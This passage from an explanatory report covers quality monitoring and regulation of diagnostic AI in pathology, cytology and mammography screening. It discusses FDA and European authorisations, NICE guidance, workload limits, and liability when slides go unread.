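Brady and colleagues expect fixed algorithms to perform worse as equipment and patients change. They recommend reviewing performance at least once a year, and again when the manufacturer releases a new version, because a version that improves results elsewhere may not do so locally. In their hypothetical example, a hospital has several CT scanners, and its software for detecting bleeding in the brain gets worse on only one of them, after that scanner is upgraded. A pathology laboratory should likewise track performance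 separately for each slide scanner.

Running these checks on a fixed reference set is much faster than waiting for new diagnoses. After a software update, the laboratory can run the new version on stored images. After a change of scanner, it has to rescan the same glass slides. After a change of stain, it has to cut fresh sections from the stored tissue blocks, because the old slides carry the old stain. Staff can then compare the scores for the same tissue before and after the change to see whether any diseased slides have crossed the threshold.

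POLARIS classified about 2% of cases differently on two scanners, a small disagreement but twice a 1% limit. Most of those changes may be harmless, so the laboratory should check specifically for diseased slides that move from flagged to withheld. If it finds any, it should reset the threshold and return to silent running.

Cytology screeners need rechecking too. New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) requires laboratories to assess them at least every six months, and at least every three months during their first year with a semi-automated device.

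### What US regulators allow

The US authorisations for prostate software are based on a pathologist reading the slide. According to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)*, pathologists use Paige Prostate's output after their initial review. They must still carry out their complete standard evaluation of the image, according to the intended use reproduced by Innolitics.

Galen Second Read, an Ibex product, checks prostate cases that a pathologist has initially diagnosed as benign. Its intended use, also reproduced by Innolitics, excludes ruling out cancer or avoiding a pathologist's assessment. A laboratory that archived prostate slides unread because either product had found nothing would be using that product outside its authorisation.

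Cervical cytology is the exception, because laboratories can archive the slides that FocalPoint labels "no further review". *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) notes that US rules require laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for automated devices, so they can't set their own terms for archiving. Federal inspectors may also ask how a laboratory ensures that the device archives the correct slides. This is a weaker safeguard than the 10% rescreening rule, which doesn't cover archived slides.

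Professional advice on partly read slides is stricter than the federal workload limit. CAP Today reports that the American Society of Cytopathology recommends an average of no more than 70 slides a day, assuming screeners read at least 15% to 20% of imaged slides in full. Under the usual counting rule, 100 imaged slides count as 70 if screeners read 20% of them in full. The society considers the federal limit of 100 extremely high and warns that it may significantly reduce sensitivity.

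US rules for radiology software do not let a mammogram go unread either. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* describes a class of image analysers that the FDA intends neither to replace a radiologist's review nor to triage cases. Software in the separate triage class may only reorder the worklist.

### The European certificate and UK guidance

Europe has gone further in mammography. On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a European certificate that allows its software to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read all remaining examinations. The company describes the certificate as the first of its kind for breast AI. It covers organised population screening, not women with symptoms, and each programme must still follow its national guidelines.

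The certificate is a major regulatory step, but it rests partly on indirect evidence. Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of that evidence, and PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, as The Next Web notes. A programme that adopts the new arrangement would lose the reading that found 45 cancers among PRAIM's normal-tagged examinations, so it should use ATMON and also have radiologists audit a random sample of cleared examinations.

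Vara also presents ATMON as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. According to The Next Web, that duty applies to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. This oversight covers the system as a whole and can lead to a site returning to full reading, but it doesn't add a second reader for an individual woman's mammogram.

UK guidance on tissue slides is more cautious. NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, set the scope for evaluating several products in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to assist histopathology for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026). Some of these products already have European approval and are in NHS use. NICE describes them as support for pathologists that should not make final decisions without a pathologist's oversight. The software may move cases up the queue for priority review and help laboratories order further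 stains early. Archiving a slide unread would fall outside this description because it would be a final decision that the slide is normal.

That position may change. Bailey writes that Getting It Right First Time, an NHS improvement programme, is about to look at autonomous AI in cellular pathology. He thinks most of the technology is nowhere near ready, but he doesn't expect that to be true for long.

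### Who answers for an unread case

Brady and colleagues write that when software contributes to substandard care, liability may extend beyond the clinician to the developer and the organisation that introduced the software, but they don't offer a rule for dividing it. An unread slide makes the division harder, because no pathologist has made a judgement about that patient. The laboratory should therefore record who chose the threshold, approved the audit and decided not to halt the scheme, and what evidence they had.
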